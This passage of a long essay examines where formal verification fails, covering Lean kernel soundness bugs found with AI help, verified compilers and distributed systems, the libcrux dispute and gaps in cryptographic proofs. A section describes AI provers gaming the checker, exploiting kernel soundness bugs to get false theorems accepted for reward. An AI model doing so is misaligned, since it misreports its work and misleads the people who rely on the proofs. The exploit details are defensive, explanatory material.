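A few days later, Lean's creator traced the bug to the way the kernel handles nested types (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). A family tree, for instance, can be defined as a person together with a list of family trees. To handle the list, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, roughly a special copy of "list" for family trees, and checks that. But some types have a "phantom" parameter, which their contents never use. These parameters did not appear in the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked what the user had written for them. A metaprogram could put a badly typed expression there and derive False from it.

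Nanoda did check that position, but it had an unrelated bug. An expression that takes a field out of a structure, such as the first member of a pair, names the structure it expects, and nanoda did not verify that name. Kumar's proof had an expression with the wrong name in the place that Lean's kernel skipped. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and the fix came a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that his AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that models had simply become strong enough to find such bugs.

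The developers pushed a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report. *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the Lean Language Reference's notes from the same day, warns that the exploit worked even against comparator and advises anyone who might receive malicious proofs to update nanoda too.

De Moura concluded that this was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. He also concluded that independent checking still works, because the attack needed two bugs in two programs. He rejected a proposal to restrict metaprograms because an attacker could still write Lean's compiled files directly or alter its memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad input on its own, in its own process.

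Lean4lean didn't help, because its code for these types was ported from the official kernel and had the same bug. Like Ariane's back-up unit, it repeated the original's design. Carneiro is also proving lean4lean correct, but the proof had not yet reached this part of the code. De Moura thinks finishing the proof would have exposed the bug. This is plausible, since *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that earlier work on the proof had already found one soundness bug.

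Lawrence Paulson, who has worked on proof assistants for decades, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that got through a proof assistant's kernel. He compared storing proofs to towing a spare car on a trailer, only for it to fail when the first one breaks down. His main complaint was that Lean's kernel contains too much. Isabelle, the HOL family and similar systems keep a few basic rules in the kernel and build things like recursive types outside it, where a mistake cannot create a contradiction. He recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle, which is a verified version of HOL Light, to anyone whose main concern is soundness.

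Paulson's point about kernel size looks right, given where this bug was. His remark about independent checkers already looked dated two days later. By the time of de Moura's postmortem, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in the official kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

### What the AI searches found

Issue 14576 was the second kernel bug that Lean's developers fixed that week. On 22 July they had released a fix for the first, which Patrick Hulin found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), only a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit that bug, so it did not affect comparator. Tristan Stérin has used Claude to search both Lean and Rocq, an older proof assistant, for proofs of false statements.

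One subtle bug involved the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal by definition. The test may miss an equality but should never report a false one, so it can confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, yet fail to confirm that A equals C. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal, so its answer for A and C depended on its earlier comparisons. Selsam found this with OpenAI's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then built two proofs of False from it. Nanoda rejected both. But the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) also describes a faulty test for whether an expression is a proposition, and nanoda accepted the false proof that exploited it.

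In September the security company Trail of Bits reported a flaw outside the kernel. Lean can settle some questions by compiling a program and running it, which is much faster than working through the definitions in the kernel but is valid only if the compiled code agrees with the logical definition. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by Trail of Bits, describes a function that extracts part of a string of text. If the function is asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, its logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string. Together the two results give a "proof" that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be derived from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

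The company found the mismatch while trying out a code-review tool with GPT-5.6. The trick is visible in the list of axioms, because Lean adds an extra axiom whenever a proof relies on compiled code. *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation* (Irving, 2025) described a simpler case a year earlier, in which the kernel evaluates a certain 64-bit number as 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 and the compiled code evaluates it as 1.

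The table lists six of these flaws and a check that would have stopped each one.

| Flaw | Fixed in Lean | What stops a false proof that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Stray variables inside some definitions | 4.32.1 | Running the kernel in a separate process |
| Unchecked phantom parameters | 4.32.2 | An up-to-date nanoda |
| Equality test that depends on earlier questions | 4.33.1 | Nanoda |
| Faulty test for propositions | 4.33.1 | Probably lean4lean, but not the nanoda of the time |
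| Memory corruption when a 32-bit counter overflows | 4.33.1 | A kernel that does not use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda |
| Compiled string function that disagrees with its definition | 4.34.0 | Reading the list of axioms |

No single check stops all six. The memory bug was in Lean's runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program needs. *Who watches the watchers* (kirancodes.me) reports a separate buffer overflow in the same runtime.

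### Why it matters who wrote the proof

Honest users are very unlikely to trigger these bugs. Lean's user-facing layer catches the badly typed expression behind issue 14576, so only someone who bypasses that layer can reach the bug. The published exploit also padded two expressions until their hashes, the short codes a program uses to compare data quickly, matched. According to VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026), this defeated the kernel's caching. Someone writing an ordinary proof would not pad expressions this way by accident.

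Repairs were also quick. Irving's bug had a fix in under five hours. For the string function, the developers merged a fix for the memory-safety problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days. A stored proof can also be rechecked on a patched kernel, which is much easier than asking a referee to reread a paper.

It is less clear whether the bugs are still rare. The release notes from 22 July to 21 August describe at least eight soundness bugs in the kernel or the code it runs on. That is a lot for one month, though they came from an unusually intensive search.

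The argument from honest users is weaker when an AI system writes the proof, because training may reward the system for every proof that the checker accepts. If the statement is false, no genuine proof exists, and the system can earn the reward only by exploiting a flaw in the checking. Rute warned in December 2025 that an AI might even exploit a true soundness bug, though he added that such tricks had been rare so far. After the Collatz episode, de Moura said that this was "going to keep happening".

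Keeping only the proofs that the checker accepts makes the problem worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system attempts 1,000 statements and finds genuine proofs of 100. For 1% of the other 900, it gets the checker to accept an invalid proof. Then 9 of the 109 accepted proofs are worthless, or about 8%. If the statements are harder and the system can prove only 10, the same 1% rate makes about half of the accepted proofs worthless. Even this understates the problem, since a system that has learned an exploit that proves False can use it to get any statement accepted.

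Selsam and Stérin set models to look for flaws, which is different from a system resorting to them in the middle of other work, but their results show that current models can find them. Klaus and colleagues' "cannot" would be true of a kernel without bugs. With a real kernel, the risk is greatest when the cryptographic code is wrong, because the system then has to prove a false theorem.

### Checking a proof from an untrusted source

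The first precaution is to keep the prover's code separate from the checker. Building a Lean project can run arbitrary programs, so the build should run in a sandbox that limits what those programs can access. A kernel in a fresh process should then check the exported proof. Lean's `lake check` command, available since October 2026, does both. Reviewers should separately check which axioms the proof uses, and any beyond the usual three should be justified.

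Several up-to-date kernels, preferably written independently, should then check the same proof. A stricter mode of the new command runs four kernels in addition to the official one. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes two kernels that come with proofs of their own. Claude wrote the first, con-leche, and proved it consistent under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem is that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a proof of False unless set theory is contradictory. Con-leche checks the 2.5 million lines of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 100 seconds.

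The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, and other kernels can check it too. This matters because relying on the official kernel alone looks circular after the summer's bugs. Lean's *Checker "kiota"*, a results page for a Rust kernel written from scratch, lists con-leche among the developments that kiota accepts. The proof doesn't cover Lean's compiler and runtime. To cover those, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. Lean's and Rust's compilers are unlikely to share exactly the same bug, so a false proof would be hard to get past both versions.

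None of this shows that the theorem matches its title. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) wrote a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. Karazoupis replaced an exact equation with such a subtraction, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfied the statement for every even number from 6 upwards. Six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as written is true.

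Reading the formal statement can take a lot of work. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of journal pages. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Of 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

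Size also makes the other checks harder, so for now the largest AI-written proofs are the hardest to check independently. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura writes that the current way of using external kernels does not scale to projects of this size. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines.

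## Where proved code meets unproved code

Even a sound proof of the right statement covers only some of the code in a working system. The proved part depends on other software, which usually has no proof, to read files, send messages and run on a processor. Since 2011, researchers have repeatedly attacked such systems to find errors, and have found most of them in the surrounding unproved code or in the formal statements the proofs relied on, and very few in the proved code.

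### What the seL4 and CompCert proofs cover

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that shares out memory and processor time and controls which programs can communicate. Its developers used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that the kernel's C code refines an abstract specification, which means that anything the code can do, the specification allows. This excludes buffer overflows and crashes inside the kernel, since the specification contains neither. Later proofs show that the specification stops programs from reading or changing data without permission. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, put the cost at twenty lines of specification and proof for each line of code in seL4's first version.

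The kernel's original proof assumed that the C compiler, a few hundred lines of assembly code, the startup code, and the hardware were correct. For some processors, a further proof connects the C code to the compiled machine instructions, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted, but the hardware still does. The proofs also do not cover timing leaks, in which one program may learn another's secrets by measuring how long the processor takes to fetch data. A correct kernel will still run a faulty program as written, although it can keep the fault from spreading.

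CompCert is a C compiler whose developers wrote most of it in the proof assistant Rocq. Its main theorem comes to this:

If the source program has no undefined behaviour and CompCert produces assembly code for it, that code behaves in a way the source program allows.

Undefined behaviour is behaviour on which the C standard places no limits, such as reading past the end of an array. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the compiler will produce any output, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. The theorem also relies on formal models of C and of the processor's assembly language, on the assembler and linker that produce the final file, and on the tools that turn the Rocq code into a runnable compiler. In 2011, the steps that read the source text were also unproved.

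### Random programs and eleven compilers

Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr tested CompCert alongside ordinary compilers in *Finding and understanding bugs in C compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that avoid undefined behaviour and end by printing a checksum of their variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums. If two checksums differed, at least one compiler was wrong, so the researchers could find bugs without working out the right answer in advance.

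Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, give a total of more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 11 in CompCert. According to kirancodes.me, CompCert's errors were in its unproved front end, and its proved optimisation passes had none. The other compilers often went wrong in optimisation, because each pass rewrites the program and must preserve its meaning in every case.

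One CompCert problem came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor. When a program needed a lot of stack memory, CompCert produced an instruction with an offset too large for its 16-bit field. The model had no limit on the offset, so the proof did not rule out the instruction. The assembler rejected it, so the mistake did not result in a wrong program. After CompCert's developers fixed the reported errors, Yang and colleagues spent about six processor-years looking for another case of wrong code and found none.

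### Three distributed systems

A distributed system depends on its surroundings in many more ways than a compiler, which reads a file and writes a file. Fonseca and colleagues studied three research systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers, which follow a protocol, a set of rules about messages, to keep the copies consistent. The proofs cover the protocol code. They assume, without proving, the behaviour of the shim layer, the handwritten code that connects the protocol code to the network and the disk.

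The researchers read the code and documentation, ran the servers while a fuzzer disturbed the network and the file system, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | Verdi removed its old copy of the data before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
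| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification let a server carry out the same request twice |
| Protocols | 0 | None, after more than eight months of work that included a specific search for them |

Several of the shim bugs came from assuming the network was more reliable than it was. Chapar's protocol is correct if every message arrives exactly once, but its shim sent messages by UDP, an internet protocol that can lose, repeat or reorder packets. A repeated packet could make an old value overwrite a newer one. A user could then read a reply to a message, look up the message itself, and get the value from before the message was written.

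Two mistakes together caused IronFleet's tool failure. The developers had packaged a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so it couldn't start. The build tool then stopped reading the output before the crash report and reported that the program had passed. It would have passed even a program that asserted "false". Unlike the Lean bugs of 2026, neither mistake was in the checker's logic.

Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the specification problem by changing seven lines of IronFleet to disable the code that ignores repeated requests. The modified program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness did not require repeated requests to be ignored. It would still have been a problem for an application programmer who expected that behavior.

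The zero in the table needs one qualification. Verdi's leading server could crash when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, because a function that listed the missing requests used up the stack memory. The function came directly from proved code, but the proof didn't account for memory use. The crash therefore didn't contradict any theorem, and Fonseca and colleagues counted it under the shim layer.

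For comparison, the researchers sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified distributed systems. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The researchers warn against comparing the counts directly, since these systems are larger and have many more users, but they have a good explanation for the difference. A protocol error gets through verification only if the specification or the verifier also has an error that hides it, whereas one mistake in the shim is enough to crash a server.

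Three prototypes are a small sample, and the researchers concentrated on the systems' own source code, so they might have missed faults in the operating system or the compiler. Their test kit, PK, links small test programs directly to the shim, without the proved code, and then repeats packets, interrupts disk writes and returns false errors. Together with checks on the specifications and tools, it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It misses the stack overflow, a verifier that reported success after the user had interrupted it, and a test program in Chapar whose assertion could never fail.

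### Proofs about a model, tests of the product

In Verdi and IronFleet, the proofs were about the code that ran. For Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what in an application, such as "interns may not create task lists", Amazon Web Services (AWS) proved properties of a model instead. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that the engineers wrote a readable model in Lean and proved, for instance, that a rule forbidding an action always overrides one permitting it. They wrote the production code separately in Rust and did not prove it correct. It has 15,693 lines, compared with 1,673 for the model.

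Differential testing connects the two programs. A fuzzer generates millions of combinations of rules, data and requests and sends them to both. For parts without a model, such as the parser that reads the rules, the engineers use property-based testing, which checks a stated property on generated inputs. One test prints a rule as text, reads it back and checks that the rule is unchanged.

Writing the proofs exposed four bugs, all in the validator, which checks rules for type errors before anyone uses them. One made the validator run forever on certain inputs. The two kinds of testing found 21 more bugs. In ten of those, the Rust code and the model gave different results, and sometimes the model was wrong. For example, the model rejected "::", a valid internet address. In another case, the two programs measured the length of a piece of text differently, and the engineers dropped the feature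 because they decided it would confuse users.

The proofs cover only the model, so they could not reveal bugs in the parser or the rest of the Rust code. Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the tests missed.

| Why the tests missed it | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The generator did not produce the right input, often because it was very unlikely | 3 | The validator's endless loop |
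| The generator did not systematically produce malformed input | 3 | A parser crash on a badly written rule |
| No test called the function | 3 | A crash when filling in a rule template |

One of the three unlikely inputs would have exposed an error in the Rust version of `in`, the operator that checks whether a user belongs to a group. A proof about the Rust code itself should have caught this error, which is the kind that matters most in software that controls access.

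By 2024 AWS was running these tests every day, giving each property six hours on four processor cores. The engineers also checked the quality of the inputs and found that, in a typical run, 35.5% of the conditions from one generator were just "true" or "false", which test almost nothing. They added a generator that reduced the share to 9.7%. They keep a small set of the generated inputs as permanent tests, which have caught tricky bugs in new features before the code was merged.

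AWS did prove the production code for its main authorization engine, which decides who can access more than 200 services and runs about a billion times a second. Chakarov and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and translated it into Java. The weak point was the specification, which had to reproduce the behaviour of an engine that had been running for about a decade. Testing an early version of the specification against the old engine exposed 13 differences. The engineers then ran both engines on live requests, using the new engine's answers only for comparison. This shadow testing found seven more differences, all due to the specification. One arose because the engineers had left milliseconds out of dates to simplify the proofs.

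The final version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ live decisions, or about twelve days of traffic at a billion decisions a second. Shadow testing exposed no errors in the proofs or the tools. But the engineers had already found and fixed several bugs in their Dafny-to-Java translator by testing it on random programs, much as Yang and colleagues had tested C compilers.

### Fuzzing lean-zip

AWS's engineers knew which parts of their own systems lacked proofs. The experiment on lean-zip in April 2026 used a tester that did not know there were any proofs. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, and proved it correct. One of its main theorems can be put in words:

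> For every byte array smaller than 1,024³ bytes and every compression level, decompressing the compressed array returns the original.

This is a strong guarantee against losing data, but on its own it doesn't cover files that another program compressed or that an attacker made by hand. A "compressor" that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it, if the decompressor did the same. lean-zip has further proofs about the parts of the standard compression format, but none about the code that opens ZIP archives.

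According to kirancodes.me, the experimenter removed the theorems and documentation from lean-zip so that Claude, an AI agent, would not give up because it knew the code was verified. Claude started 16 fuzzers, which ran for about 19 hours and tried 105,823,818 inputs. Claude also wrote 48 files by hand, based on known attacks on zlib. The search found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

A night of automated attacks found no memory errors in the Lean code, while C versions of zlib have had them for decades. This is partly because Lean prevents ordinary programs from writing outside an array, regardless of what has been proved about them. The search was aimed mainly at crashes and memory errors, so it was a weaker test of whether the decompressed data was correct.

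The agent found two faults outside the proved code. One is in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads a compressed file's size from the archive's header and tries to allocate that much memory without checking whether the archive is that large. A 156-byte archive whose header gives a size of several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash.

The other fault was the buffer overflow in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime allocates n + 24. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum doesn't fit in 64 bits and wraps round to 23. The program can then read an enormous amount of data into a 23-byte space, and whatever doesn't fit overwrites other memory. A malicious archive could trigger this through the same unchecked size field. Lean's release notes dated 14 April 2026 describe the fix, which reports an out-of-memory error instead and adds similar checks to other allocations.

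### The libcrux dispute

Everybody agreed that lean-zip's archive parser had no proof, but critics and developers of libcrux, a cryptographic library from Cryspen, argued in public about what its proofs covered. The library includes ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, a method for digital signatures, both designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The dispute was about libcrux's code and proofs, not the security of the methods themselves.

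*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unproved code. One was a byte-order error that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another let a counter overflow, which could make the software reuse a number that must never be used twice with the same key.

A mistake in libcrux's ML-DSA code shows why ordinary tests can miss such errors. A signature contains a list of numbers, and the verifier has to reject it if any of them is too large. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) reports that, for the smallest version of ML-DSA, libcrux used a limit of 262,066 instead of the standard's 130,994. The signature format cannot represent a number above 131,072, so the check never rejected anything. An honest signer stays below the correct limit, so a test that signs a message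 and verifies the signature will still pass. Cryspen merged a fix on 4 March 2026 and credited the discoverer.

The other four errors were in the formal specifications and proofs.

| Part | What it contained | What it should have contained |
|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM decompression specification | A rounding constant of 1,664 | 2^(d−1), where d is the number of bits |
| ML-KEM encryption specification | A sum of polynomials in two different representations | A conversion before the addition |
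| ML-KEM serialisation proof | A statement that 12-bit values fit in 1 bit | 12 bits |
| ML-DSA multiplication specification | x times x | x times y |

With d = 10, for example, the faulty specification decompresses 0 to 1, because 1,664 divided by 1,024 and rounded down is 1. The right answer is 0, which libcrux's Rust code returns. Symbolic Software, Kobeissi's company, reported no wrong results from the running code for any of the four errors. But an attempt to prove correct code against a wrong specification should fail, and these errors had remained for months or longer.

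Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* traces the three ML-KEM errors to proofs in modules that the build system accepted by default without checking. Some of these modules were slow to verify, and the critics found no automated process that turned the full check on. The project's documentation listed one of the unchecked modules as fully verified. Even a full check would have missed the ML-DSA error, because the proofs relied on axioms that described multiplication correctly, while the wrong definition that contradicted them was hidden from the prover.

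Cryspen replied before Symbolic Software published these four errors. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) wrote that libcrux was still a pre-release library, that its documentation recorded which modules had proofs, and that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". He also described nine years of experience with HACL*, an earlier library that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers had twice found errors in its specifications. More often, users had found bugs in the unproved C that adapts the library to different machines. This unproved code comes to 1,800 lines, compared with 135,000 lines of C and assembly generated from proved code.

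If "verified code" means the Rust code that runs, the four errors do not contradict Bhargavan's claim. But on Symbolic Software's evidence, some of that code should not have been called verified, because nothing had checked its proof. Bhargavan also wrote that all the code had to pass verification before any change was merged, which is hard to reconcile with a build that skipped modules by default.

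Kobeissi also examined AWS's verified cryptographic library and found the same types of failure, but AWS handled them differently. It systematically documented the limits of its proofs, ran the proofs automatically and explained clearly what they covered. Kobeissi uses "verification theatre" to mean a gap between what a project claims to have verified and what it has verified.

Hax translates libcrux's Rust code into a form suitable for proofs. If the translation is wrong, the proof is about a different program. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, describes three kinds of gap: the translation can change what the code means, the proof library can include an operation without stating what it computes, and a programmer's annotation can add an unproved fact. For instance, a sum that is too large stops the program in Hax's model but silently wraps round in the version that users normally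 run, as it did in Lean's runtime.

Kobeissi wrote five programs to demonstrate these gaps. The programs show what could get past Hax, but they are not evidence of errors in libcrux. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) accepts that Hax provides real verification of arithmetic with explicit bounds and of loops with a fixed range. Cryspen itself counts its model of Rust's core library as part of the trusted base.

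Cryspen's *hax 0.4* (2026) adds a route from Rust to Lean through a different translator and reports more testing of the core-library model. An accompanying tutorial covers one of the criticised defaults. If a programmer does not explain why a loop must end, an older Lean version of Hax requires a proof that 0 is less than 0. Lean rejects the module, so the programmer notices the problem. The same default is much more dangerous in a project that configures its build system to accept the module anyway.

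### Where to aim the tests

In HACL*, the adapter code makes up a little over 1% of the C and assembly but has caused more bugs than the specifications. Fonseca and colleagues likewise traced the 16 bugs they found to components that typically have only a few hundred lines. Code this small can be tested very thoroughly, and testing it will probably find more bugs per hour than testing the proved code.

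Many errors at the boundary involve values that normal use never produces, such as a signature number just over its limit, a file size close to 2⁶⁴, or a server half a million requests behind. A tester can read the proof's assumptions and generate inputs on both sides of each limit. The same method works for outside libraries. Cryspen found bugs in Rust's own libraries for processor-specific instructions by testing them against the formal specifications that its proofs use.

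Verification tools need to be tested on cases where verification should fail. Fonseca and colleagues did this and found a fault in IronFleet's build tool. A project can regularly run two such tests, one that submits a false statement and one that stops the prover halfway through, and confirm that the build fails both times. It should also run every proof in full before a release, even if the slow ones take all night.

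Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that looks for gaps in a specification by disabling random pieces of a program until a damaged version still verifies. The tool took an average of 18 attempts to expose the missing rule about repeated requests in IronFleet when they ran it on one function, and 8,015 when they ran it on another. They already knew which functions to try, and without that knowledge the search could take a long time.

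Proved code still needs testing as part of the whole system, with realistic amounts of data, because a proof that ignores memory use cannot rule out a crash like Verdi's. Shared layers such as Lean's runtime also need their own tests. Even if lean-zip's archive parser had checked every size field, the overflow would have remained in the runtime for any other Lean program that read a file.

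## Security proofs in cryptography and the attacks they did not cover

A verified library can compute a cipher exactly as its specification requires even if the cipher is easy to break. Cryptographers have not proved outright that any of today's public-key schemes is hard to break. Such a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Cryptographers therefore rely on conditional proofs called reductions, which show that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that no one has yet solved.

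### How a reduction works

Full Domain Hash, a signature scheme that Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway analysed in the 1990s, has a short security proof. The signer publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps secret the two primes whose product is N. A hash function H turns any message m into a random-looking number below N. To sign m, the signer uses the primes to find a number s for which s^e leaves the remainder H(m) when divided by N. Anyone can check the signature without knowing the primes.

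Cryptographers write the threat model as a game. In the game for RSA signatures, the attacker knows the public key, N and e, can request signatures on any messages, and wins by producing a valid signature on a message the signer never signed. The hard problem is the RSA problem, which is to find x, given N, e and a random number y, such that x^e leaves the remainder y when divided by N.

Suppose a program called Forger often wins the game. The proof builds a second program, Solver, which uses Forger to solve the RSA problem for a given y. Solver simulates the signer without having the primes. It can do this because the proof treats H as a random oracle, an ideal random function that Forger can evaluate only by querying Solver.

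1. Solver guesses which of Forger's q hash queries will concern the message that Forger eventually forges.
2. For every other query, Solver picks a random r and answers with the remainder of r^e. The answer looks random, and if Forger later wants that message signed, Solver already has the signature, r.
3. For the guessed query, Solver answers y.
4. If Forger then forges a signature s on that message, s^e leaves the remainder y, so s solves the RSA problem.

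Solver guesses correctly one time in q. If no program with Solver's running time can solve the RSA problem with probability above ε, Forger's chance of winning is at most q·ε.

If the RSA problem is hard and the hash function H behaves like a random function, the proof rules out every attack that the security game allows, including attacks nobody has thought of. For example, it rules out multiplying two signatures to get a valid signature on the product of the two messages, which would work if messages were signed without hashing.

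### Loose reductions

The factor q can cost a lot. Take ε = 2⁻⁸⁰ and an attacker who computes 2⁴⁰ hashes, which a desktop graphics card can do in well under an hour. The proof then guarantees only that

> the attacker's chance is at most 2⁴⁰ × 2⁻⁸⁰ = 2⁻⁴⁰,

or about one in a trillion. A buyer who had heard that the scheme was "as hard to break as RSA" would have expected one in 10²⁴. To restore the bound of 2⁻⁸⁰, the designer needs a problem with ε = 2⁻¹²⁰, which requires a larger N and makes signing slower.

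Cryptographers call a reduction tight if it loses only a small factor and loose if it loses a large one. A loose reduction is a weak guarantee, but it doesn't imply that an attack exists, and nobody has found one that exploits the factor q in Full Domain Hash. In other settings, an attack can exploit the loss. If 2⁴⁰ people each have an 80-bit key and an attacker wants to break into any one account, a single guess checked against all the accounts succeeds with a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁰.

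### The error in OCB2's proof

OCB2 is a method for both encrypting a message and protecting it against tampering. It appeared in 2004 with a security proof and became part of an international standard in 2009. In *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, Inoue and Minematsu (2018) showed that an attacker who had seen a single encrypted message, and mostly knew its contents, could forge messages. They wrote that OCB2 was widely believed to be secure because of its proofs. Inoue, Iwata and colleagues (2019) also attacked OCB2's confidentiality in a longer paper with the same main title.

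OCB2 encrypts blocks of data with a component that is secure only under certain restrictions, which OCB2 sometimes violated. The published proof replaced the component with an ideal version as though the restrictions were always met, so the theorem about OCB2 was false even though the theorem about the component was correct. Bernstein (2018), a cryptographer, called the story "terrifying", although he noted that the related OCB3 seemed safe and that Rogaway, who designed both schemes, had been recommending OCB3 for years.

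A proof assistant would have rejected any use of the component's theorem without a proof that OCB2 met the theorem's restrictions. Human readers are less strict, and often they don't read a security proof at all. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) describes conference papers with 50-page proof appendices that the reviewers were not required to read.

### Attacks outside the model

Researchers found an attack on Wi-Fi's WPA2 protocol that did not contradict either of its two correct security proofs. When a device joins a protected network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) reports that this handshake had resisted every attack except password guessing for over a decade. Researchers had proved that the key stays secret and, separately, that the encryption using it is secure.

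The encryption numbers each packet and combines the number with the key to produce a stream of bits that hides the data. It must never use the same number twice with the same key, because that repeats the stream. Combining two packets hidden by the same stream cancels it and reveals a lot about their data. A device installs the key and starts counting when the third handshake message arrives. If its reply gets lost, the access point sends the third message again. Many devices then reinstalled the same key and restarted the count, and an attacker could cause this at will by blocking the reply.

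The first theorem still held because the attacker never learned the key. The second assumed that packet numbers do not repeat. Neither proof modeled key installation, the step between the parts of the protocol they covered. Researchers have since built models in which the attacker can exploit repeated packet numbers. The attack appears in these models when the countermeasures are missing, and the models support a proof that the patched protocol keeps the key secret. One of the models took about twelve person-months to build, much of it spent on understanding the standard.

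Side channels are a more general omission. The attacker in a security game sees only the inputs and outputs that the rules allow, but a real attacker can also measure how long a chip takes or how much power it draws. Suppose a program correctly checks a 16-byte authentication code by comparing one byte at a time and stopping at the first mismatch. Guessing the whole code at once could take up to 2¹²⁸ attempts. But the program rejects a wrong first byte slightly sooner than a wrong second byte, so the attacker can find the bytes one by one with at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, each repeated often enough to average out the noise. Paul Kocher described timing attacks on private keys in 1996, and in 1999 he and two colleagues described attacks that use power measurements. Programmers respond by writing code whose running time doesn't depend on secrets. Whether they succeed depends on the compiled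 program and the chip it runs on, so a proof about the cipher can't establish it.

### SIKE's hard problem

SIKE was a method for agreeing on secret keys, and its designers hoped it would withstand quantum computers. To break it, an attacker had to find a secret map between two elliptic curves, a problem that looked very hard. But for the other party to complete the exchange, the public key also had to include where the map sent certain points on the first curve. SIKE's security therefore depended on a special version of the problem, in which the attacker knew this extra information.

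In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used the hints and a theorem from 1997 to recover the secret. By then SIKE had reached the fourth round of a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Breaking it took an hour on a laptop, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The reduction was still valid, but the problem it relied on was now easy to solve.

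SQIsign, a signature scheme that also relies on maps between elliptic curves but does not publish such hints, has fared better. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) lists it among the nine. Describing both schemes as resting on "the isogeny problem", after the mathematicians' name for these maps, hides the difference that mattered, which is whether the scheme publishes hints.

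### When the ideal hash function is a real one

The proof for Full Domain Hash treats H as a random function, but the H in a product is a short, public program. The same idealisation supports the Fiat–Shamir transform, which many blockchain systems use to prove that somebody carried out a long computation correctly. In the interactive version of such a proof, the verifier sends random challenges, and the prover can't cheat because it can't predict them. Fiat–Shamir replaces each challenge with a hash of the conversation so far, so the prover can publish the whole proof at once and anyone can check it.

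The Fiat-Shamir transformation replaces a verifier's random challenges with the output of a hash function, and its security proof treats the hash as a random function. Theorists had long known protocols for which the transformation is insecure with every real hash function, but they had built those protocols to fail. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) showed that it is also insecure for GKR, a standard and widely studied protocol. The computation to be proved can contain the hash function and so work out the challenge in advance, which lets a cheating prover get a false result accepted. The security proof does not cover this attack because a random function cannot be written into a program.

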